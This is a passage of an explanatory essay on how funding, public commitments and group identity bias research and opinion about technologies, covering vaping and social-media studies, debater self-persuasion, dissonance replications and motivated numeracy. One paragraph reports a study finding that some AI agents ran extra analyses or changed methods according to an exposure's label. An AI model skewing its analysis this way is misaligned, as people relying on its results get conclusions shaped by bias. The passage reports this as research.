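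*Tobacco and vaping industry skews studies to favor its commercial interests* (2024), by the campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, turned that figure into "91.5 times more likely". This confuses odds with probability. About one in 20 studies without a tie found no harm, so studies with a tie could be at most about 20 times as likely to find none. On the percentages above, they were about 12 times as likely. That is still a very large difference, but the bar for finding harm is low. Finding a harmful substance in the vapour does not show whether vaping is safer than smoking, which is what the public dispute is mostly about.

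Studies with ties to drug companies also tend to favour e-cigarettes, which is hard to explain by simple self-interest because these companies sell competing nicotine patches and gum. Vidaña-Perez, in *The fallacy of science is science*, analysed 697 articles on vaping and found that ties to tobacco companies multiplied the odds of a favourable result by about 30, and ties to drug companies by almost three. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* found that, among 404 earlier publications, those with ties, mostly to drug companies, were about twice as likely to favour e-cigarettes. One possible explanation is a selection effect, in which researchers who help smokers quit may be more likely both to work with drug companies and to welcome anything that might replace cigarettes.

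### Social media

Social media companies control much of the data that outside researchers need. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

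Editors and reviewers had ties too. If anonymous reviewers resemble the few who allowed journals to name them, about 80 per cent of the papers had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. A tie can be anything from a salary to one joint paper, so this does not mean companies influenced 80 per cent of the research. But public records also miss many ties. They included only 14 per cent of the company-funded years that editors listed on their CVs.

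Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared research topics and found industry ties unusually common in work on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. Research on users may divert attention from how companies design their products. But the comparison cannot show whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers who already had those priorities. The study also did not test whether papers with ties reached findings more favorable to the companies. Two of the study's four researchers disclosed that they had accepted conference accommodation that Google or Meta paid for.

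### How funding can change a result without fraud

A funder can bias a study's result without anyone falsifying data, because every study involves choices with more than one defensible option. The first choice is what to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes projects sponsored by the food industry, 40 per cent of which were about lack of exercise and 10 per cent about highly processed food. Both affect health, but a food company would much prefer the public to worry about exercise.

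Researchers must then choose a comparison. According to the same paper, most industry-funded drug trials in a 2006 overview compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a rival's drug is better.

The dose participants receive can also bias a study. Soule, Rossheim and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden flaws in e-cigarette industry-funded studies*, warn that industry research on vaping can contain flaws of this kind. The anti-smoking committee describes one of their examples, a study funded by the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs, in which participants took ten three-second puffs from each product. Regular vapers puff for about 5.6 seconds and smokers for less than two, so participants probably got less nicotine than usual from e-cigarettes and more than usual from cigarettes. This would have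 made the e-cigarettes look less addictive.

The choices researchers make when they analyze data can also affect the results. Researchers at a consultancy that Juul paid assumed that nobody vaped in 2010 when they estimated how vaping had affected smoking rates. The journal's editors retracted the article because available data contradict this assumption, as they explain in the *Retraction Note* to Foxon, Selya and colleagues (2023). None of the researchers agreed to the retraction. In *Increased e-cigarette use prevalence is associated with decreased smoking prevalence*, Foxon, Selya and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with newer data and a range of starting years, and reached the same conclusion.

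Critics' analyses involve such choices too. In a study of pigs, partly paid for by a seller of non-GM grain, researchers graded stomach inflammation on four levels and compared severe cases with all the others combined. Severe inflammation was more common in GM-fed pigs, but Sánchez and Parrott (2017) point out in *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* that mild and moderate inflammation was more common in pigs on ordinary feed.

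Researchers also choose what to publish and how to word it. According to a review cited in *New image, same tactics*, researchers in Juul-sponsored trials reported or properly declared only 46 per cent of the outcomes they had specified in advance. Wording may explain why the conclusions of sponsored drug studies matched their results less often than those of other drug studies. Among phone papers whose titles stated a finding, all six funded by industry had titles stating that there was no effect, compared with six of the 11 funded publicly.

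### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a nicotine inhaler to help people stop smoking. It tests the inhaler against nicotine patches, randomly assigning 500 smokers to each. Suppose also that the inhaler works exactly as well as a full-strength patch, and 10 per cent of people quit for a year with either. Each row of the table adds one choice to those above it.

| Choice | Reason for it | Quit with inhaler | Quit with patch |
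|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength patch, everyone counted, one year | The fairest test | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Use a low-strength patch | Fewer side effects | 50 of 500 (10%) | 35 of 500 (7%) |
| Measure at three months | Fewer people lost from the trial | 100 of 500 (20%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Count only people who followed the instructions | Shows what the product does when people use it properly | 92 of 400 (23%) | 63 of 450 (14%) |

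The company can now announce that people who used the inhaler properly were 64 per cent more likely to quit, since 23 ÷ 14 is 1.64. Every figure is true and each choice is defensible, but the announcement would badly mislead a smoker choosing between the inhaler and a full-strength patch. The last choice also leaves out the 100 people who did not use the inhaler properly, perhaps because it irritated their throats, and only eight of them had quit.

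A critic could mislead people with the same trial by saying that nine in ten inhaler users were smoking again within a year. That is also true, but it leaves out that patches did no better.

### Innocent explanations

A company that has already tested a product privately will rarely pay for a large trial unless it expects success. If 64 per cent of the products tested by companies worked, compared with 50 per cent of those tested by other funders, honest studies would produce about the same risk ratio that Lundh and colleagues found. Guillemaud and colleagues note that the studies with industry ties may have examined better crops. This explanation fits the phone studies less well, because a phone company cannot choose a safer kind of radiation to test the way a drug company can choose a better drug. It also does not explain why sponsored researchers' conclusions matched their results less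 often.

Companies can also fund researchers who already agree with them. This changes no one's opinion, but it lets those researchers do more work, which shifts the published evidence. In the social media research, there were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, possibly because of industry money. The misinformation papers received about half as many citations each, so the two topics had similar total citations.

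A study's result may also affect whether the paper shows a tie to a company. Guillemaud and colleagues suggest that a company may prefer not to be named as the funder of an unfavourable study, and that academics may be more willing to invite a company's scientists to be co-authors when the findings are favourable.

Independent researchers can also be biased, since they may have strong opinions about the technology. Huss and colleagues warned that public agencies or charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who might overestimate the effects of phone radiation. Sánchez and Parrott examined 35 studies that critics often cite as evidence that GM food is harmful, and concluded that each broke at least one basic standard. In one study, researchers fed mice GM soya without measuring its isoflavones, plant chemicals that resemble sex hormones and vary greatly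 in amount between soya varieties. But Sánchez works for an association that GM crop companies fund. The review gives good reasons to doubt the 35 studies, but it cannot show that they were worse than studies that found no harm, which the two researchers did not examine in the same way.

### Designs that help to separate the explanations

The best design would assign funders to studies at random, as Mayraz assigned participants to be farmers or bakers. Murrie and colleagues came close when they led forensic experts to believe that one side or the other had hired them. Their experiment rules out the possibility that each side simply picked experts who already favored it. But the experts only scored case files, so the experiment can't show how much a sponsor affects a whole study, where the sponsor may also choose the question and the comparison.

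When researchers cannot randomly assign funding, they can compare studies that ask the same question about the same product. This removes the bias that arises when companies fund studies of only their best products, but the researchers a company chooses may still differ from others. Comparing the same researchers' work with and without company money would help address this, provided the researchers did not take the money because they expected a good result. The people classifying the findings should not know who funded each study.

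Comparing a study's original plan and drafts with the published version gives more direct evidence, because it can show whether a conclusion or an outcome changed. It cannot reveal choices the sponsor made before the plan was written, such as the low-strength patch in the example. Reanalysing the data can show the effect of some of those choices, as it did for the 16 Cities Study, but only if researchers collected the right data. For example, no reanalysis of the inhaler trial could show how a full-strength patch would have performed.

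A reviewer can also check whether a conclusion depends on sponsored studies without knowing why they differ from other studies. In the Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, 15 of the 83 studies that reported their funding had support from the tobacco or vaping industry. The reviewers tested whether including these studies affected the combined estimates they contributed to. If a result holds without the sponsored studies, the dispute over the sponsors' motives matters much less.

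## Do people who have taken a public position judge new evidence fairly?

People can have a stake in a technology without having money in it. A scientist who has campaigned against nuclear power for twenty years would find it embarrassing to change her mind, and so would a columnist who has promised readers that nuclear power will solve climate change. Commitments like these could bias how they read new evidence. But people usually believe the positions they take in public, so a one-sided reading may come from the belief rather than the commitment. To separate the two, researchers need to study people who argue for positions they did not choose, as competitive debaters do.

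### Debaters who argue an assigned side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued over 19 motions. One motion was to break up technology companies that own both a platform and products sold on it. Another was that states should aggressively fund geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, instead of trying to limit climate change. The organisers announced each motion, assigned debaters at random to support or oppose it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare without research. Everyone knew the sides were assigned at random, so the assignment gave debaters no reason to think their side was stronger.

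The debaters answered a survey before they knew the motions, another after preparing but before speaking, and a third straight after the hour-long debate. The table shows the gap between supporters and opponents of a motion. A positive number means that each side leaned towards the position it had to argue.

| Measure | What debaters did | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
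| Factual beliefs | Gave the probability that a statement was true, when its truth would help one side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | Gave the probability that supporters would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations | Divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.20 of a step |

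The confidence question left out the debater's own room, so it measured faith in the case and not in one's own speaking. For the first two measures, debaters could win a prize, with a chance of winning of

1 − (*R* − *r*)²

where *r* is the probability they stated and *R* is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. This rule rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely, and says so, has a 79 per cent chance of the prize. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, her chance falls to 75.

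Supporters and opponents held the same factual beliefs before they knew the motions. Fifteen minutes of preparation created a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation in both factual beliefs and confidence. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen supporter would give an answer more favourable to the motion than a randomly chosen opponent about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the roles made no difference. The gap in donations was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards.

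This is self-persuasion, coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. The effect varied a great deal between motions. On geoengineering, the gap in factual beliefs was about twice the average. On breaking up technology companies, it was about average, and the gap in confidence was in the opposite direction. Estimates for single motions are rough, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

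The effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. The debaters' average over all three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, 21 per cent of the 0.87 average across seven earlier experiments. Without the donations, the figure for the two belief measures would be about 28 per cent. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics with plenty of room for self-persuasion. In 2019, other researchers repeated one of the seven, the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues, and found an effect about half as large.

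A quarter of a standard deviation is still substantial compared with the effect of politics. Debaters who had been randomly assigned 15 minutes earlier to support a motion gave factual answers 7.2 points more favourable to it, while those whose political leanings matched the motion gave answers 4.6 points more favourable. However, most of the debaters were fairly liberal students, so politics probably divided them less than it divides the public.

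### Why debate and higher pay did not remove the bias

If people reason impartially, an hour of hearing the other side should bring their views closer together. The debaters did learn from it, as the average number of arguments they could name for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online tournaments. But the gap in factual beliefs narrowed by only about two points, which could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence widened slightly. The experiment had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller change. Most of the factual gap remained the next day, after the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion.

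Political differences did shrink during the debates, from 4.6 points to 1.4 on factual beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because the debate gave people a continuing incentive to defend their randomly assigned side, and many had to argue against their own politics. If that is right, a televised debate between an advocate and a critic of a technology will do little to bring the two closer, whatever its effect on the audience.

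The researchers also varied the prize for accuracy in the online tournaments, between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but a fall that large could easily happen by chance. The larger prize therefore did not remove the bias, although it may have reduced the gap in confidence. Debaters with more than the median years of practice had less than half the factual gap of the others, but the same gap in confidence.

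Part of the explanation is that people prepare arguments for one side. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and half an argument more that they considered "very strong". Someone who looks mainly for arguments on one side should expect to find more there, and should allow for that when judging which side is stronger, but the debaters apparently didn't. A statistical analysis attributed 44 per cent of the gap in confidence to this imbalance, but only 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs. Something else must have made convenient facts seem more likely, and the experiment does not show what.

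Self-persuasion may also help debaters. Those whose beliefs happened to match their side earned slightly higher scores from the judges, though the evidence for this is weak. Experienced debaters also know about the bias. When the researchers asked the judges to predict it, the judges overestimated the factual gap by about a third and were almost exactly right about confidence.

Debaters drop their position after an hour, whereas public advocates and critics usually choose theirs and keep it for years. Random assignment makes the experiment convincing, but it also prevents the experiment from measuring how much a decade of campaigning adds to the effect. There is some reason to expect a larger effect in campaigners, since they spend those years collecting arguments for one side. But a campaigner who began as a firm believer has less room to become more convinced.

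### The older evidence from cognitive dissonance

Psychologists long explained why people stick to their positions with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and that they often relieve it by changing a belief. In a 1959 experiment, he and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify the lie, so the people who received it had to convince themselves that the task was enjoyable. On this theory, an expert who freely and publicly endorsed a technology would feel pressure to keep believing in it.

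This evidence now looks much weaker. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a standard version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. The original 1983 experiment had ten people in each group. Most of the new participants were students asked to write arguments for higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. The experimenters stressed to some of them that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about neutral topics.

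Dissonance theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would change their minds more, because they had no excuse. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference. But students who had argued for higher fees did have different attitudes to the fees afterwards than students who had written about something else. Arguing a position seems to have mattered, as it did for the debaters, though merely thinking about higher fees for five minutes could also explain the difference. Replying to commentaries in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) said that earlier studies of this kind were often too small and that the results raised substantial concerns about the method's reliability.

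The best-known account of a failed prediction has also been called into question. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the group had shown little interest in recruiting until the flood failed to come, and then held its beliefs more firmly than ever and sought publicity. Readers have often applied the story to investors and political movements.

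Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that this account is false, citing the researchers' own recently unsealed notes. Martin's followers had sent out press releases, published her messages in magazines and pressed visiting teenagers to join before the predicted date. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered. On the night itself, Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", challenged the members to admit failure, then announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote down the message explaining why the flood had not come only after that.

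Kelly also describes later studies of religious groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting did not increase, and sometimes fell, after a failed prophecy. In a comment under *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team itself clung to a failed prediction. Another objected that a few authors protecting their careers are very different from a crowd of disappointed believers.

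When a promised technological breakthrough does not arrive, many supporters probably lose interest and stop talking about it. Those who keep talking will be the most committed, and this selection effect can make the movement sound more certain than before.

### How forecasters explain failure

The psychologist Philip Tetlock provides better evidence on failed predictions. Over about two decades, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if the main rival view was right. These answers determine how much experts should change their confidence in their own view once the outcome is known.

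An expert who is 80 per cent sure of her view, and says that an event is four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, should lower her confidence to 50 per cent if the event happens. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had come true readily took credit, but those whose forecasts had failed changed their views much less than their earlier answers required.

The forecasters Tetlock studied explained their failed predictions in a range of ways. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power said the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. The table applies the explanations Tetlock collected to two imaginary forecasters, an advocate who said driverless cars would be everywhere by 2020 and a critic who said no driverless taxi would ever carry paying passengers.

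| Explanation | Advocate | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The timing was off | They are still coming | The taxis will disappear when investors stop paying for them |
| It nearly happened | One fatal accident set the whole industry back | Regulators came close to banning them |
| The conditions were not met | Governments never passed the laws I assumed | I meant taxis that work anywhere, in any weather |
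| Something unforeseeable intervened | The pandemic stopped road tests | Nobody could have foreseen so much investment |
| It was the right mistake | Optimism got the research started | It is better to warn too much than too little |

Any of these explanations could be true. But experts who had been wrong found them more convincing than experts who had been right, who seldom wondered whether they had just been lucky, and this suggests bias. Experts who understood the world through one big idea relied on such explanations most. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so they were not merely saving face in public. He could not assign beliefs at random, however, and an expert with good reasons for her view may be right to keep it after one surprise. It helps that the experts had said in advance what the surprise would mean, so their reactions can be compared with their own earlier answers.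 Public forecasters of bitcoin's price and other contested outcomes rarely make such a statement.

### Researchers who analyse the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) tested whether working from data prevents researchers' strong views from affecting their conclusions. It used records of an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as state health care. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

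Of the pro-immigration teams' estimates, 5.9 per cent were positive and statistically significant and 2.8 per cent were negative and significant. For anti-immigration teams the figures were 3.7 and 11.9 per cent. The two groups' average estimates differed only slightly until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' skills, experience and academic disciplines. The gap then widened to the equivalent of moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. About two-thirds of it came from five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or arriving each year. No single choice mattered much, but some combinations produced extreme results, and only teams with strong views used the most extreme combinations. Other participants, who rated each team's method without seeing its results, gave moderate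 teams the highest marks.

Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the researchers' views were not randomly assigned. The records do not show whether a team tried several methods and kept the one it liked. It can also be unclear which result a team would welcome. In a comment on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a reader notes that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will *reduce* support for social programmes.

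The most serious criticism came from Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but argued that these depended on a coding error. Four teams had each ended up in their own discipline category, so the adjustment for discipline effectively removed their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the link between views and results was no longer statistically significant. They also estimated 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant link only in the version that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two similar ones.

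In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the charge of a coding error was false and that nothing in the criticism required them to change their conclusions. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, *The new rule in economics* (2026), mocked the original paper for marking results as significant at a looser threshold than usual, and the reply for loosening it again. That complaint does not apply to the paper's main gap, which comfortably met the usual threshold. A more serious problem is that the result appears only after one adjustment and disappears when that adjustment treats four teams differently, which makes it weak evidence that researchers' views shaped their results. Still, competent researchers can clearly get very different answers from the same data, which leaves room for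 bias.

Experiments on how researchers judge other people's work are stronger evidence because they use random assignment. In one that Borjas and Breznau describe, psychologists reviewed a manuscript on the well-being of student activists. The copies differed only in whether they reported that the activists were better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it reported that the activists were better off.

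Even so, a match between a person's views and conclusions does not prove motivated reasoning. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents, programs that can analyse data by writing and running code, the same made-up medical records, changing only whether patients were said to have received a COVID-19 vaccine, been exposed to an unnamed "X", or drunk alcohol. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused throat cancer when it was labelled as alcohol, and least likely when it was labelled as the vaccine. Honest prior beliefs could also produce this pattern, so Yang examined how the agents worked. In the medical task, there were signs that some of them ran more analyses or changed their method according to the label. Such a step-by-step record rarely exists for human researchers.

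### Should an intellectual commitment count as a conflict of interest?

Journals and advisory panels commonly ask experts to declare payments from companies. Scholars disagree about whether experts should also declare that they have built a career on a hypothesis or campaigned for a cause.

Gordon Guyatt and colleagues argued in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010) that panels writing medical guidelines should treat intellectual and financial conflicts as equally important. They proposed that experts with an important conflict of either kind could help interpret the evidence but not decide the recommendation. In 2018, John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski similarly argued that nutrition researchers should disclose their advocacy and any diet they strongly favour. Another argument is that counting only financial conflicts is unfair, because a company scientist must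 declare a conflict while a lifelong campaigner against the company need not. *Why Policy Needs a Research Red Team*, by the American Council on Science and Health, states that conflicts of interest in academia are "often ideological rather than financial". The council is an advocacy group that has accepted corporate donations, and companies gain if the public sees their academic critics as equally conflicted, but the fairness argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

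Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that opinions should not be treated as conflicts of interest. Everyone who knows a subject has opinions about it, so a rule against them would apply to every expert. Experts can refuse payments, but they can't avoid having views. Such a rule could also exclude people because of who they are or what they have lived through, such as patients with the disease under discussion, and it could draw attention away from money, which institutions can control. One might add that a company's money pushes all the research it pays for in one direction, whereas researchers' opinions often differ and may partly cancel out, though this argument fails in a field where nearly everyone agrees.

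The debating experiment supports one premise of Guyatt's side, that people can become biased with no financial interest in the answer. The two sides differ over what institutions should do about this, which the experiment does not settle. Much of the difficulty comes from treating private opinions and public commitments as the same thing. Nobody can check a private opinion, but a signed petition, a published forecast or a paid post at a campaign group is as easy to record as a payment. A panel on geoengineering could ask its members to list these. If it excluded everyone who had argued about geoengineering in public, it would lose many of the people who know most about the subject, and some of those who remained might hold equally strong views they had never published.

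## How much does group identity shape opinions about a technology?

Most people with an opinion about nuclear power have no money in it and have never campaigned for or against it, but changing their minds may still strain relationships with friends or colleagues who share that opinion. Kahan, Peters and colleagues argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that people therefore tend to interpret evidence in ways that keep them in agreement with the groups they depend on. They call this identity-protective cognition.

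One argument starts from how little one person's opinion affects policy. Suppose a better policy on nuclear waste would be worth £1,000 to a voter, and her opinion has one chance in ten million of deciding the policy. Getting the facts right is then worth a hundredth of a penny to her, but if she disagrees with everyone she knows, she could lose their trust, or even work. This pressure can affect what she believes without her calculating any of this or noticing that she is protecting herself. If everyone responds this way, the public can stay divided over facts that scientists have largely settled.

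The argument applies less well to people whose opinions have consequences, such as an engineer who will lose her job if she is wrong about a reactor. It also applies to few subjects. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans do not divide politically over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones, and they think facts rarely become symbols of group loyalty. Opinions about cryptocurrency seem to have become such symbols among some holders, and opinions about AI may be becoming symbols for political camps.

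### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good subject for an experiment because few people had heard of it. Those who had heard of it liked it, so some researchers expected support to grow as the public learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on about 1,850 Americans in December 2006 and reported the results in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and in a journal article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

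About 1,500 participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit. A questionnaire had sorted participants by their values. Hierarchical individualists, who favor free markets and respect for authority, usually play down the dangers of technology. Egalitarian communitarians, who favor equality and collective responsibility, usually take them more seriously.

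| Group | Read only the definition | Also read the two paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The average hardly changed, but the two groups moved in opposite directions, and the gap between them changed by about a third of a point. The effect is small, and so is the sample. Only 350 people read the paragraphs, and the researchers then split them by values. They also used a looser significance test than usual, which looks only for differences in the predicted direction.

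The experiment gives a better reason to doubt that familiarity breeds support. Of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the others. But the first group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. A selection effect is more likely, in which people who worry little about risk are more inclined to read about new technologies.

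It is less clear that anyone was protecting an identity. In 2006 neither group had a position on nanotechnology to defend, so participants may simply have applied what they already believed about industry. Suppose two readers both begin with odds of 1 to 1 that the benefits outweigh the risks. One thinks companies usually deliver what they promise, so the paragraph on benefits doubles her odds and the paragraph on risks cuts them by only a third. The other thinks companies usually hide dangers, so the first paragraph raises his odds by half and the second halves them. Their final odds are

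1 × 2 × ⅔ = 4/3, a probability of 57 per cent

1 × 1½ × ½ = 3/4, a probability of 43 per cent

Balanced information has divided two people who both updated correctly, given their beliefs about companies.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

If people divide over a technology because they misunderstand the evidence, people who understand evidence better should divide less. Kahan, Peters and their colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of made-up results. One version showed what happened to patients who did or did not use a new skin cream.

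| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which shows that people who used the cream did worse. Someone in a hurry will notice that 223 is more than 75, or more than 107, and conclude that the cream works. The other versions swapped the column headings, or presented the same numbers as data on how banning concealed handguns affected crime. Overall, 59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong.

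On the skin cream problem, people who scored higher on a numeracy test did better, and politics made no difference. On the gun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. Participants with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data went against them. For participants with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the sums when the obvious answer threatens their group and otherwise accept it.

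Even if that is right, it may not be motivated reasoning in the strict sense. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy*, a philosophical critique, reconstructs the process that Kahan described and finds that it involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning. A numerate conservative who recalculates because she dislikes her first answer reaches the correct one by a sound method. Her bias affects when she decides to recalculate, as with the subjects who played the green car company's lawyer.

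The finding spread widely, but most later studies have not reproduced it. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people favored welcome answers overall, but did not find that numerate people did so to a greater degree. In an email that a statistics blog published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that it was unfair to call this a failed replication. He and Peters also argued that such studies need a large sample of typical Americans, while critics had often used small samples of whoever was available.

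Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, met that objection by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population and that one of the original researchers had agreed in advance was suitable. They reused the original numbers and asked about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half only 2, although that difference could be due to chance.

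Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the numeracy effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. The evidence is now strongly against the idea that being good with numbers makes people more partisan. The evidence for a smaller bias among people in general is better but uneven. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Americans similar problems about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, all bitterly contested in politics, and found no such bias.

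Part of the bias may come from the difficulty of the task. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people about a table on the supposed effect of Muslim prayer rooms on support for extremism. Participants favored the answer that fitted their ideology. When they saw the same table again with percentages added, the bias fell substantially. Instructions on how to calculate the percentages helped only slightly. Participants with little reason to care about the answer may have skipped the calculation and guessed from what they already believed. That fits the wheat-price experiment, in which people's wishes influenced their judgments more when they were less certain.

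### When unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised the two most common designs in this research. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion, so that it pleases some readers and annoys others. In the other, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. Both designs use random assignment, which would normally show what caused a difference in judgment. But changing the conclusion also changes how plausible the study seems to a reader, and changing the party changes how reliable the source seems. Either could change a reader's judgment even if the reader had no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

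Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that living near a nuclear plant does not raise the risk of cancer. She reads a study and thinks its methods are as likely to be sound as unsound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it half the time. If the study finds no extra cancer, the probability that its methods are sound is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64 per cent

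If the same study finds extra cancer, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17 per cent

She should therefore think much less of the same methods when they produce an answer she did not expect, even if she has no preference about which answer is right. An anti-nuclear campaigner who is 90 per cent sure of the opposite should do the reverse, and each will probably accuse the other of bias.

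In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan tried to design experiments that could separate motivated reasoning from honest updating based on prior beliefs. Researchers can also measure people's prior beliefs and control for them statistically. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, people were still 8 points more likely to give the right answer if it suited their politics, though errors in measuring prior beliefs could account for some of that difference.

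A better approach is to give people no new evidence. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans factual questions about six disputed subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. A randomly chosen group first said whether they agreed with moral statements on the same subjects. On average, this group's factual answers were almost identical to those of the other participants, but thinking about values had moved people on the left and the right towards the beliefs typical of their own side.

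Tappin and colleagues' objection does not apply to these participants, who had no study to judge and no source to trust. Barron and colleagues suggest that thinking about a value changes which facts people remember. They also found that participants did not distort their beliefs to avoid giving money to charity or to persuade someone else to give. Money has had more effect in other experiments, such as those on wheat prices and commissions. None of the six topics was a technology, but this is still the strongest evidence here that group loyalties can affect factual beliefs even when people see the same evidence.

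### Do arguments drive the two sides further apart?

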